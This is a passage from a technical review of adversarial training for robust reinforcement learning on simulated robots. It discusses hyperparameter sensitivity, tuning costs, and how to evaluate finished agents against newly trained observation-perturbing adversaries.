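| 0.5 | 184 | 284 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 228 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 220 | 14 |
| No adversary | 121 | 239 | 23 |

An ε of 0.5 was best on all three tasks, so a designer may be able to tune ε once and reuse it. But on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop, the other four values gave less robust protagonists than training with no adversary. On the sparse-reward task, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the return to zero. The last row comes from a separate set of results, where QARL at ε = 0.5 scored somewhat higher (197, 308 and 43), so small differences between that row and the others mean little. Returns were less sensitive to the threshold ξ. On Cheetah-Run, values from 5 to 100 gave returns between 233 and 267, although the returns at 5 and 100 were no better than RARL's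 245.

These techniques therefore replace one tuning problem with another that is sometimes easier. The settings most likely to carry over between tasks are those without units, such as ε, the number of critics in UACER and the preserved fraction p, although the evidence for p comes from a single task. Settings in units of force, return or height need a new value for each robot. RACER has several, because it keeps QARL's force limits and return thresholds and adds danger thresholds for each robot's height, speed or angle.

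An automatic schedule also depends on the adversary's training budget. QARL lowers the temperature while the protagonist's return against the current adversary stays above ξ. If the adversary is poorly trained, that return stays high and the curriculum advances quickly, before the protagonist has faced a competent opponent. With more adversary updates per round, the return would fall sooner and the same ξ would slow the curriculum down. A threshold tuned at one update ratio may therefore be wrong at another. In the QARL, UACER and RACER experiments, both players trained for five episodes per iteration, so the results don't show how large this effect is.

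## Why tuning is harder with an adversary, and how sensitivity is measured

An adversary could make tuning harder in five ways. It adds settings to tune, and the best value of one may depend on another. The protagonist also has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Results may vary more from run to run, and the protagonist's training return is no longer a reliable measure of its performance. Experiments have measured the last two effects, while the other three are supported by argument, small calculations and evidence from neighbouring fields.

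### More settings to search

Trying three values for each of four settings takes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If the adversary adds five settings, the same search takes 3⁹ = 19,683. One tuning run in the population experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues cost about 80 cents in rented computing. At that price, with one seed per combination, the smaller search would cost about 65 dollars per task and the larger one almost 16,000. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, Vinitsky and colleagues tried six combinations of two learning rates and three values for the weight PPO gives to observed rewards relative to its own value estimates, and kept the adversary's perturbation limit fixed.

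Nine hyperparameters is a fairly small number. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 24 in PPO and 22 in Soft Actor-Critic, excluding those that describe the networks. Adding an adversary with its own copy of PPO could double the number of PPO hyperparameters to tune.

Tuning many settings doesn't require trying every combination. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compared automatic tuning methods on ordinary reinforcement learning, with a budget of ten full training runs. On Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing up and lower scores are better, random search reached 78 when it tuned only PPO's learning rate and 83 when it tuned 11 settings. On the same task, the score for PB2, a method that adjusts settings during training, worsened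 from 94 to 305. With a different algorithm on the Pendulum task, PB2 improved from 207 to 78 as the number of settings grew. The effect of tuning more settings therefore depends on the tuning method and the task, and nobody appears to have measured it for an adversary's settings.

### Settings that interact

An engineer can tune settings one at a time if they don't interact, but this fails in the one-weight game from the theory section. The table gives the number of gradient steps, counting both players, needed to cut the error a hundredfold.

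| Protagonist's step size | 7 adversary steps per round | 30 adversary steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 155 | 1,330 |
| 0.5 | diverges | 127 |

An engineer might start with a protagonist step size of 0.1 and seven adversary steps. Raising the step size alone makes training diverge, and adding adversary steps alone makes it more than eight times slower, so the engineer keeps the original settings. But making both changes together gives the fastest training of the four combinations, because the larger protagonist step works only if the adversary takes enough steps to respond to it.

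In ordinary training on Acrobot and Pendulum, Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters. Both tasks are simple, and neither has a second learner whose learning speed must match the first's. No one seems to have done a similar analysis with a learned adversary.

The closest measurement comes from supervised learning. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on pictures that an algorithm had altered to cause mistakes. They varied the perturbation limit and the share of altered pictures in each batch, testing 50 combinations per dataset with ten runs of each. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, robustness fell sharply if the limit was 0.3 or more and every training picture was altered. Yet the most robust classifier in a later search used a limit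 of 0.49 and a share of 86 per cent. It recognised 93.4 per cent of altered test pictures, compared with 17.6 per cent after ordinary training. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the best combination was a limit of 0.049 and a share of 48 per cent, and robustness had several peaks and valleys. Duesterwald and colleagues concluded that no single choice of the two settings would work everywhere.

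The study is only an analogy for reinforcement learning. Its attacker recomputes an alteration for each picture and has no policy to train, so it has no learning rate or update ratio. Altering one picture doesn't affect the next, whereas pushing a robot changes all of its later states.

### A moving target

The protagonist faces a different opponent after every adversary update, whereas in ordinary training the simulator's rules stay the same. A hyperparameter setting that works early in an adversarial run may therefore fail later.

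Training with an adversary could undermine tuning methods that save computation by stopping weak runs early. Eimer and colleagues found that in ordinary training, agents with good settings tended to learn quickly and those with bad settings soon fell behind, so early results are a useful guide. With an adversary, a high early return may only mean that the adversary has not learned much yet. Researchers would have to rank the same settings at several points in training, with and without an adversary, to find out whether early results are misleading more often when there is one.

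### Variation between runs

The friction tests of Vinitsky and colleagues let us compare variation directly. For each robot, the table gives the standard deviation of the return, averaged over the eight tests. These figures combine variation between seeds and between episodes.

| | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 139 | 415 | 524 | 610 |
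| HalfCheetah | 1,005 | 445 | 1,260 | 1,071 |
| Ant | 471 | 376 | 271 | 408 |

Training with one adversary tripled the spread on Hopper, but more than halved it on HalfCheetah and reduced it by a fifth on Ant. Part of the increase on Hopper came with higher returns, but the spread also rose as a share of the average return, from 29 to 45 per cent.

Where the spread does grow, tuning takes many more training runs. The number of seeds needed to detect a given difference in return rises with the square of the standard deviation, so tripling it requires nine times as many seeds. An experiment with five seeds, the number Wu and colleagues used, would then need 45 to be equally precise.

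### When a high return means a weak adversary

Vinitsky and colleagues explain why the usual way of tuning, choosing the settings with the highest return, fails in adversarial training. The return may be high only because the adversary was weak, or low because the protagonist is weak, with no gain in robustness. The invented results below for three adversary learning rates illustrate both cases.

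| Adversary's learning rate | Return at the end of training | Average return on separate tasks | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 90 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.0003 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

At the lowest rate, the adversary barely learned, so the protagonist reached a training return of 90 without having to become robust. At the highest rate, the adversary disrupted training so badly that the protagonist never learned the task. Choosing the setting with the highest training return would give a protagonist with a worst-case return of 20, although another setting achieved 55. Choosing the setting with the lowest training return, in the belief that harder training builds robustness, would give an even lower worst-case return.

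A more thorough search can make the mistake larger. If an automatic tuner can change the adversary's learning rate and perturbation limit, it can usually raise the training return by weakening the adversary or setting the limit to zero.

Vinitsky and colleagues measured this problem with a swap test, in which protagonists trained with a single adversary did not keep their high training rewards when the opponent changed.

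### Choosing settings on separate tasks

To avoid this problem, Vinitsky and colleagues followed standard practice in supervised learning and used separate tasks for training, validation and testing. They trained each protagonist against its adversaries, then scored it without an adversary on validation tasks that changed the robot's mass and friction, so a weak training adversary could not inflate the score. For Hopper, they multiplied each by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They chose the settings with the highest average validation return and trained again with ten seeds. The final results come from the eight friction tests, which they did not use to choose the settings.

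The choice of validation tasks still matters. On Hopper's validation tasks, protagonists trained with a single adversary averaged a return of 1,094, slightly below the 1,182 of protagonists trained with no adversary. A designer who relied on these tasks would have abandoned the adversary, even though training with it nearly doubled the return on the final tests.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* also reports that the best settings depend on the test. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, protagonists trained at several perturbation limits were tested against adversaries of strength 0.2, and the best training limit varied with the test adversary. The method also has a weight that balances ordinary value estimates against worst-case ones. A weight of 0.6, which favours the ordinary estimates, worked better against weak test adversaries, while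 0.4 worked better against strong ones. Designers therefore need to decide which disturbances matter before they tune, and if they test with a learned adversary, they have to tune that adversary too.

They may also want to limit how much nominal return they give up. Duesterwald and colleagues did the equivalent for classifiers by discarding settings that reduced ordinary accuracy too much. Without this limit, their best SVHN classifier recognised 40.0 per cent of altered pictures and 70.9 per cent of ordinary ones. When they allowed ordinary accuracy to fall by at most 14 percentage points, recognition of altered pictures dropped only to 38.3 per cent, while recognition of ordinary ones rose to 85.6 per cent.

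### A measure of hyperparameter sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues measure how much of an algorithm's performance depends on tuning it separately for each task. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so they first convert them into normalised scores. Let p(e, h) be the average return on task e with settings h, and let p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) be the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task, across algorithms and settings. The normalised score is

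Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

For a set of tasks E, the hyperparameter sensitivity of an algorithm is

Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

The first term is the average score when each task gets its own best settings. The second is the highest average score possible when every task uses the same settings.

| Settings | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average |
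|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

In this invented example, tuning each task separately gives setting A for task 1 and B for task 2, with an average score of 0.95. The best single setting for both tasks is C, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is Φ = 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an algorithm good, since one that fails equally with all settings has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the separately tuned score.

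Their other measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings that a person must tune per task to keep 95 per cent of the separately tuned score. Let n be the number of settings, h* the best fixed choice and hᵉ the choice for task e. Then

d = n − max Σᵢ 1[hᵢᵉ = hᵢ* for every task e]

where the maximum covers all choices of hᵉ that satisfy

(1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, hᵉ) ≥ 0.95 × (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h)

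The sum counts the settings that can stay at their fixed values on every task. If tuning the learning rate alone reaches the 95 per cent threshold, d = 1. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity but very different values of d, and the one with the higher d takes more work to tune.

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to ordinary PPO and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or estimates. They tried five values for each of four settings and ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times on each of five simulated robots. None of the variants both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. Three of them rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action. All three raised both the tuned score and sensitivity, and two raised sensitivity by more than the score. Better benchmark results can therefore come with a greater need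 for tuning, even without an adversary.

The best settings differed widely between quite similar robots. For one variant, the best policy learning rate was 0.00001 on Hopper and 0.01 on Swimmer, a thousandfold difference. Some variants gained little after the researchers had tuned the first three settings, while others improved with every additional one.

The measures would need two changes before they could be applied to adversarial training. Adkins and colleagues use the average return during training as their performance score, which would be higher when the adversary is weak. They also leave out combinations that diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs and average only the successful runs of the rest. If the adversary makes training diverge more often, this rule could hide much of the added difficulty. Counting a diverged run as a score of zero would keep it in the results.

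In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity by sampling settings across a wide region and comparing the resulting scores on fourteen tasks, instead of reporting only the best scores. They found that teaching the critic to estimate advantages did not make Soft Actor-Critic less dependent on its settings. Their study took about 27,000 runs, compared with more than 4 million for Adkins and colleagues.

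*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) estimates each setting's influence from the rank correlation between its value and performance. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari games, but on several robot tasks it mattered less than the number of actions that an algorithm called ACT plans at once. Rank correlation can miss the influence of a setting whose best value lies in the middle of its range, because performance rises and then falls as the value increases. Perturbation limits may well behave this way, and if so, rank correlation would be a poor measure of their influence.

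### Sensitivity to seeds and sensitivity to settings

Pinto and colleagues list robustness to training initialisations among RARL's advantages, meaning that results vary little when only the random seed changes. A method with this property can still be highly sensitive to its hyperparameters. With a perturbation limit that is far too large, for example, every seed may fail in the same way. The smaller spreads on HalfCheetah and Ant with one adversary are consistent with the robustness claim, but the larger spread on Hopper is not.

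Unlike Pinto and colleagues, Vinitsky and colleagues found that a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness. They suggest that the results may differ because Pinto and colleagues carefully chose where the adversary pushes. If so, the original method's success depended partly on a choice that a person has to make for each robot.

There is also some evidence that an adversary can make tuning easier. Domain randomisation, an alternative to adversarial training, randomly varies properties such as friction within a range that a person has to choose. On HalfCheetah's validation tasks, a friction range of 0.1 to 0.9 led to an average return of 3,864, compared with 5,659 for ordinary training. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 worked much better. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that adversarial training needs no such range. However, it does need a perturbation limit, and they tested only one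 value, so their experiments do not show which method is harder to tune overall.

Seeds can also distort the choice of settings. Eimer and colleagues tuned algorithms on one group of seeds and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. In the table, lower scores are better on both tasks. DEHB is a tuner that uses short runs to screen settings.

| Task and tuning method | Seeds per setting during tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
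|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| Acrobot, random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot, random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 1 | 78 | 841 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 3 | 133 | 171 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 5 | 134 | 661 |

With one tuning seed, the search often chose settings that did well on that seed by luck. Three seeds gave more reliable choices in the random search and PB2 examples, but using more than three generally made the results worse again. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. They recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget and range of settings. Vinitsky and colleagues tuned only on seed 0 and included it among the ten seeds in their final results, so their chosen settings may partly reflect luck on that seed.

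### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the hyperparameter sensitivity of adversarial and ordinary reinforcement learning using the measure of Adkins and colleagues or a similar one. Such a study could start with their four PPO settings and add five for the adversary: its learning rate, entropy bonus, perturbation limit, update ratio and starting time. It would then test every trained protagonist on the same held-out changes in mass and friction, followed by new adversaries with a fixed training budget. The performance score would come from these tests, not the training return.

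All methods should share one codebase. In *How Stable are Baselines*, Janssens (2025) ran three standard algorithms in three software libraries and found that identical settings could produce significantly different results. The ranking of the algorithms mostly stayed the same, but a sensitivity experiment also requires comparable scores.

The study should also include robust training without a learned adversary. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) examines methods that add a robustness penalty to the ordinary training objective. It describes the penalty's weight as one of the most important hyperparameters, which researchers usually choose by trying many values. The paper's method raises the weight when the policy is not robust enough and lowers it otherwise. If penalty methods turned out to be as sensitive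 to their hyperparameters as adversarial ones, the difficulty would come from seeking robustness rather than from training a second learner.

Three measurements would separate the possible causes. The first is the sensitivity of ordinary PPO to its four settings. The second is the sensitivity of adversarial PPO to the same four, with the adversary's settings held at their defaults. If the second is higher than the first, the adversary has made the protagonist's own settings harder to choose. The third is the sensitivity of adversarial PPO to all nine settings, which shows how much the adversary's own settings add. The third need not be the highest, because a larger search can also find a better single configuration for all tasks, which lowers Φ.

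With three values per setting, five tasks and ten seeds, the full grid needs 984,150 runs. If each run uses 3 million steps for the protagonist, as in the PPO study, about the same for the adversary, and 3 million for a fresh adversary, the total is about 9 trillion steps. Adkins and colleagues used 13 trillion steps, which took about 4.5 years of computing time on a single GPU, so the grid would take about three years at the same speed. A random sample of 500 combinations would take about a month and could estimate Φ, but it would contain too few combinations with shared values to estimate d well.

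Noise would also make adversarial training look more sensitive by comparison, because it has more settings and therefore more combinations to pick from. If every combination were equally good, the true sensitivity would be zero. But if each ten-seed average had a standard error of 0.05 on the normalised scale, picking the highest averages would give a Φ of about 0.07 with 81 combinations and 0.11 with 19,683. Choosing settings on one group of seeds and calculating their scores on another removes this bias. Repeating the experiment with a larger training budget for the adversary would show whether a better-trained adversary makes the remaining settings easier or harder to choose.

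## Testing finished agents with newly trained adversaries

A study of hyperparameter sensitivity needs a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on the adversary used in training. One way to get it is to train new adversaries against the finished protagonist. But these adversaries also have learning rates and training budgets, so poor tuning can distort the measurement as well as harm the agent.

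### Why the test gives only an upper bound

The test has four steps.

1. Freeze the protagonist's weights.
2. Train an adversary against it from random starting weights, under a fixed perturbation limit.
3. Run the pair for many episodes and average the protagonist's return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other adversary settings and seeds, and report the lowest average.

Zhang and colleagues explain that when the adversary falsifies observations, step 2 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose optimal policy is the adversary's best response to the protagonist. The adversary can learn by running the protagonist, without access to its weights. This result assumes that the protagonist acts on the current observation alone. For protagonists with memory, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary memory too.

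In practice, nothing guarantees that any of the adversaries finds this policy. If the test trains n adversaries, ν₁ to νₙ, against protagonist μ, the lowest return found, M(μ), is only an upper bound on the worst-case return W(μ):

M(μ) = minᵢ R(μ, νᵢ) ≥ W(μ)

If all the adversaries are weak, M(μ) is far above W(μ), so the protagonist looks more robust than it is. Adding adversaries can only lower M(μ) or leave it unchanged.

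Adversaries that fall short of the worst case by different amounts can also reverse the ranking of two protagonists. In the earlier example, the protagonists scored 65 and 60, but their worst-case returns were 20 and 60. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence than a high one. An adversary that reliably topples a robot proves that the robot is vulnerable, but even if a thousand adversaries fail, they may all have been badly trained.

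The inequality holds for true expected returns, but the test estimates them by averaging over a limited number of episodes. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages biases the result downwards. Suppose 150 adversaries are equally strong and returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 between episodes. With 50 episodes per adversary, the lowest average would be about 370 below the true value, and with 1,000 episodes it would be about 80 below. Running the selected adversary again on new episodes removes this bias.

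### Three attacks and what each one learns

Researchers commonly use three learned attacks, all of which falsify observations. They differ in what the neural network has to learn.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced Robust Sarsa, an attack that trains a critic on trajectories of the frozen protagonist and has no policy of its own. An extra term in the training objective keeps the critic's estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, and the range of action changes it covers grows gradually from zero. During the test, the attack searches for the false observation that leads the protagonist to the action with the lowest estimated value.

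This critic learns from a protagonist that is not under attack, so it estimates the loss from one bad action followed by normal behaviour. Even a perfect critic of this kind would not always produce the best response, because that response may involve accepting a small loss now to set up a fall later.

SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' attack, solves the full reinforcement learning problem described above. Its policy outputs a change to every number in the observation, and the algorithm clips the result to the permitted set. With unlimited training and a large enough network, it could find the best response, but it may have a lot to learn because the policy chooses 11 numbers at every step on Hopper and 111 on Ant.

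Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), divides this problem between two components. The director, a learned policy, chooses the direction in which to push the protagonist's action. The actor, which is not trained, calculates a false observation that pushes the action in that direction. The director's output has only as many dimensions as the protagonist's action, which is eight on Ant. The paper presents PA-AD as generally more efficient than SA-RL. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs gradients from the protagonist's network to calculate the false observation.

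### The 2021 protocol

For each agent in their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries and 30 Robust Sarsa critics with different settings. They added four simpler attacks, such as random noise, ran 50 episodes of each, and reported the lowest average.

An ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah had a return of 7,117 without an attack and 489 under Robust Sarsa, which mostly stopped it from moving. SA-RL's learned adversary made it run backwards, for a return of −660. Testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have suggested that an attack could do little worse than stop the robot.

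In the full results, however, Robust Sarsa left five of the 28 agents with a lower return than SA-RL did. No attack can do better than a best response, so in these cases even the strongest SA-RL adversary seems to have fallen short of one. The gaps range from 244 to 539 points, and with 50 episodes per adversary some of them could be noise. Four of the five agents had trained with ATLA, which uses adversaries of the SA-RL type, and may have learned to resist that type in particular.

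The search ranges also differed between agents. For agents trained with ATLA, Zhang and colleagues chose the fresh adversary's learning rates from between 0.3 and 3 times those of the adversary used in training. For the others, they used the same multiples of the agent's own learning rates. This keeps the search small but assumes that the most damaging rate is close to one that worked for a different purpose. If that assumption holds better for some defences than for others, the comparison is biased.

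To save compute, Zhang and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries against only one of the 21 agents in each configuration. They chose this agent by ranking all 21 with Robust Sarsa and simpler attacks and taking the median. The reported agent is therefore typical in its resistance to those attacks, but it may not be typical in its resistance to SA-RL.

### Two thousand adversaries per agent

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 adversaries against each agent, far more than the 30 to 216 used in the earlier studies they cite. They compared six defences on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Andam and colleagues introduced the self-adjusting penalty weight described earlier in a companion paper published the same month. There they applied the same test to eight methods and gave the computing time for each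 attack.

The table combines the two papers. Its last column shows how often each attack found the lowest return. Nine agents appear in both papers, so there are 33 distinct agents in total.

| Attack | Settings | Adversaries per agent | Training steps per adversary | CPU-hours per agent | Agents for which it found the lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 200,000 or 1 million | 172 | 17 |
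| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 | 12 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 | 4 |
| All three | 776 | 2,328 | – | 1,382 | 33 |

The 2,328 adversaries come from 776 combinations of settings with three seeds each, although the companion paper describes every adversary as a different configuration. For SA-RL and PA-AD, the combinations cover two learning rates and other settings such as the entropy bonus. PA-AD's learning rates range from 0.0001 to 0.01. For Robust Sarsa, the combinations cover the critic's learning rate, the weight of the smoothness term and how quickly a slower copy of the critic follows the original.

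Testing six methods on one robot took about 8,292 CPU-hours, and testing eight took about 11,056. For all three robots, the companion paper's test took 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on a single processor core. These figures exclude training the agents and the extra tests used to select them. The adversaries for one agent trained for about 4.2 billion environment steps in total, roughly 2,000 times the agent's own 2 million training steps.

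PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time but found the lowest return for only four agents. Robust Sarsa found the lowest return for 17 agents, with the fewest adversaries and the least training. Some of its margins are so small, such as 4,028 against 4,033, that a different set of seeds could reverse them. Others are very large. On Walker2d, one agent trained against PA-AD adversaries had a nominal return of 5,781, which fell to 4,701 against the best of 600 SA-RL adversaries and to 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. Evaluating this agent with SA-RL alone would have shown a loss of 19 per cent instead of 72.

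Robust Sarsa's success is surprising because SA-RL and PA-AD are the attacks designed to find the best response to an agent. It implies that many SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries were still far from the best response. In the 2021 experiments, SA-RL beat Robust Sarsa against 23 of 28 agents, but Robust Sarsa was tested with only 30 hyperparameter settings instead of 144. The agents were also different, so the extra tuning may not fully explain why the results changed.

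Andam and colleagues ran each adversary for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. This average is a steadier estimate than the ordinary mean, but it can hide failures. If an adversary topples a robot in 200 of 1,000 episodes, and the return is 0 in those episodes and 4,000 in the others, the mean is 3,200 and the interquartile mean is 4,000. The upper-bound argument applies to the mean. Many of the reported standard deviations exceed 1,000, so the two averages could differ substantially.

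The way the researchers selected agents may also have made them look more robust. For each method, they trained agents with many different settings and discarded those with poor nominal returns. They screened the rest against a small set of adversaries, 20 in the main study and 40 in the companion paper. They then tested the remaining agents against the full set and reported the one that did best. As the theory section showed, choosing the highest score favours agents whose adversaries have learned least. This bias can grow with the number of candidates, which differed between methods. Advis, the main study's own method, had at least 90 combinations of training settings, while SA-Reg, an older penalty method, had at most 72. Training a second set of adversaries against the selected agents, with new seeds and settings, would give a fairer score.

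### Strong settings for one defence are often weak for another

Andam and colleagues trained 432 PA-AD adversaries against each of six defences, one for each combination of adversary settings. For each defence, they selected the 5 per cent of combinations (about 22) that left the agent with the lowest returns, then compared these lists between defences.

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

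J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two lists of 22 settings that share 11 contain 33 different settings, so their similarity is 11/33, or 0.33. Two lists of 22 drawn at random from the 432 settings would share about one, for a similarity of about 0.03.

The similarities between defences were low, so Andam and colleagues conclude that researchers have to tune the adversary separately against each defence.

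| Adversary's learning rate | Return of agent A | Return of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 900 | 2,600 |
| 0.001 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 2,900 |

Across all three rates, the lowest returns are 900 for A and 1,500 for B, so B is more robust. Suppose B is an established method, A is a new one, and the researcher tuned the adversary on B. Reusing the rate that lowered B's return most, 0.001, gives A a return of 2,400 against B's 1,500, so the new method appears more robust even if the researcher did not intend to favour it.

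Low overlap could have causes other than a real difference between defences. An adversary's success depends partly on its seed, so two runs of the same 432 settings against the same agent might also produce different top lists. The paper does not report that comparison, which would show how much overlap to expect when the defence stays the same. Many settings may also do almost equal damage, in which case their order is arbitrary and using the wrong list would barely weaken the attack.

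A more direct measure would be how much less damage adversaries do when their settings are reused from another defence. Researchers could take the strongest settings against one defence, use them to train adversaries against a second, and compare the agent's return with the lowest return found for that second defence. The sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues would also work here, with defences in place of tasks and the adversary's damage as the score.

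### Ranking agents by their worst results

When a test produces hundreds of returns for each agent, the agents' ranking depends on how researchers summarise those returns. Andam and colleagues compared five agents across 432 PA-AD adversaries. One agent never had a catastrophically low return, but a different agent ranked first by both mean and median, even though some adversaries had defeated it almost completely.

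To see the cause, suppose that agent A gets a return of 4,500 against 400 of the 432 adversaries and 300 against the other 32, while agent B gets 3,500 against all of them.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 300 | 3,500 |
| Average over the worst 5% of adversaries | 300 | 3,500 |
| Average over the worst 20% | 2,937 | 3,500 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 3,878 | 3,500 |
| Mean | 4,189 | 3,500 |
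| Median | 4,500 | 3,500 |

The mean and median mostly describe the unsuccessful adversaries. Adding a hundred useless learning rates to the grid would raise A's mean without making A more robust, but it would leave the minimum unchanged. The max-min objective concerns the best response, so the minimum is the closest of these summaries to what robust training is meant to improve.

The averages over the worst adversaries are Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) values, which Andam and colleagues recommend alongside the minimum. With 2,328 adversaries, CVaR at 1 per cent averages the 23 lowest returns. It depends less on one lucky adversary than the minimum does, and the fraction can be small where a single failure would be unacceptable and larger elsewhere. The choice of fraction can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2 per cent of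 adversaries or fewer, but worse when it covered more.

CVaR still depends on the grid. Adding weak settings increases the number of adversaries, so the worst 5 per cent includes more mediocre ones. Values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same grid. The minimum also depends on the number of adversaries. An agent tested against 2,328 adversaries will usually have a lower minimum than an equally robust agent tested against 30.

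### Searching with fewer settings

Searching a grid of 776 settings takes a lot of compute, so Andam and colleagues tested whether random search could find equally strong adversaries with fewer settings. They used Robust Sarsa against agents trained with PA-ATLA, which is ATLA with PA-AD adversaries. They ran random searches of 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings, drawn from the same ranges as the grid. None found a stronger adversary than the grid search did, but the larger searches came closer.

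The odds of drawing a strong setting may explain this. If each random draw has a 5 per cent chance of landing among the strongest 5 per cent of settings, the chance that at least one of k draws does so is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 30 per cent for 7 draws, 76 per cent for 28 and 94 per cent for 56. A 95 per cent chance of reaching the strongest 1 per cent takes about 300 draws, more than twice the grid's 144 settings. Random search can therefore find a strong adversary in a small number of draws, but the minimum depends on the few strongest, which the search will often miss.

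Andam and colleagues prefer the full grid for published comparisons because it tests every agent with the same settings and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Random search may be good enough during development, when an engineer only needs to reject fragile agents. The experiment covered one attack against one defence, and Robust Sarsa has only three settings to tune, so the result may not carry over to PA-AD, which has five. Neither kind of search uses earlier results to choose the next setting. Andam and colleagues plan to add automatic tuning of adversaries to *advrl*, the software library they released with the study.

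### Training steps and the number of adversaries

The test has two budgets that are easy to confuse: the number of adversaries and the number of environment steps for which each one trains. The 2026 test has far more adversaries than earlier tests, but none of its adversaries trains for more than 2 million steps. A larger hyperparameter grid makes it more likely that one adversary has suitable settings, but doesn't show whether that adversary had finished learning.

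A curve of the protagonist's return against the adversary's training steps would show this. If the curve is flat by 2 million steps, further training with the same settings is unlikely to lower the return. If it is still falling, the reported return is too high. Zhang and colleagues and both 2026 papers report the damage done by finished adversaries but give no such curve.

The nearest data in the 2021 paper concern the protagonist's training budget rather than the adversary's. Zhang and colleagues saved one type of ATLA agent at five points during training and tested each copy with Robust Sarsa. On Hopper, the returns were 716, 631, 1,089, 3,181 and 2,244. Robustness generally increased with training, but the copy saved at 80 per cent of the run did better than the final one. The attack may have been weaker against that copy. SA-RL later reduced the final agent's return to 1,772, so the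 Robust Sarsa figures can be several hundred points too high.

The missing curves matter because a defence may slow the adversary's learning without improving the agent's worst-case return. Suppose two agents have a nominal return of 4,000. Agent A has a worst-case return of 1,000, and the adversary halves the gap between the agent's return and that value every 500,000 steps. Agent B has a worst-case return of 500, but each halving takes the adversary 2 million steps.

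| Adversary's training steps | Return of agent A | Return of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,750 | 2,975 |
| 2 million | 1,188 | 2,250 |
| 4 million | 1,012 | 1,375 |
| 8 million | 1,000 | 719 |

After 2 million steps of adversary training, B appears almost twice as robust as A, although its worst-case return is half of A's. If adversaries learned at this speed under every setting, training thousands more for 2 million steps each would give the same wrong ranking. Real learning curves are less regular, and an adversary can also get stuck at a poor strategy. More steps would not help then, but another seed or learning rate might.

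Undertrained adversaries can sometimes be detected without a curve. A larger perturbation limit permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the worst-case return can't rise as the limit increases. If the measured return rises by more than noise can explain, the adversaries at the larger limit must have failed to find the worst-case attack. Andam and colleagues tested three methods with Robust Sarsa at three limits on each robot, and the returns fell or stayed about the same every time. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because adversaries can miss the worst-case attack at all three limits without the return rising.

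Training the strongest adversaries for longer would be a better check and would take fairly little extra compute. Extending the 20 strongest SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries against an agent from 2 million to 20 million steps would need 360 million more steps, about 9 per cent of what the full set already uses. Recording the return during this training would produce the missing curve. The 20 strongest at 2 million steps may not include the adversaries that learn slowly but eventually do the most damage, so the experiment should also extend a random sample of the others.

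## Comparisons with ordinary training and with methods that train no adversary

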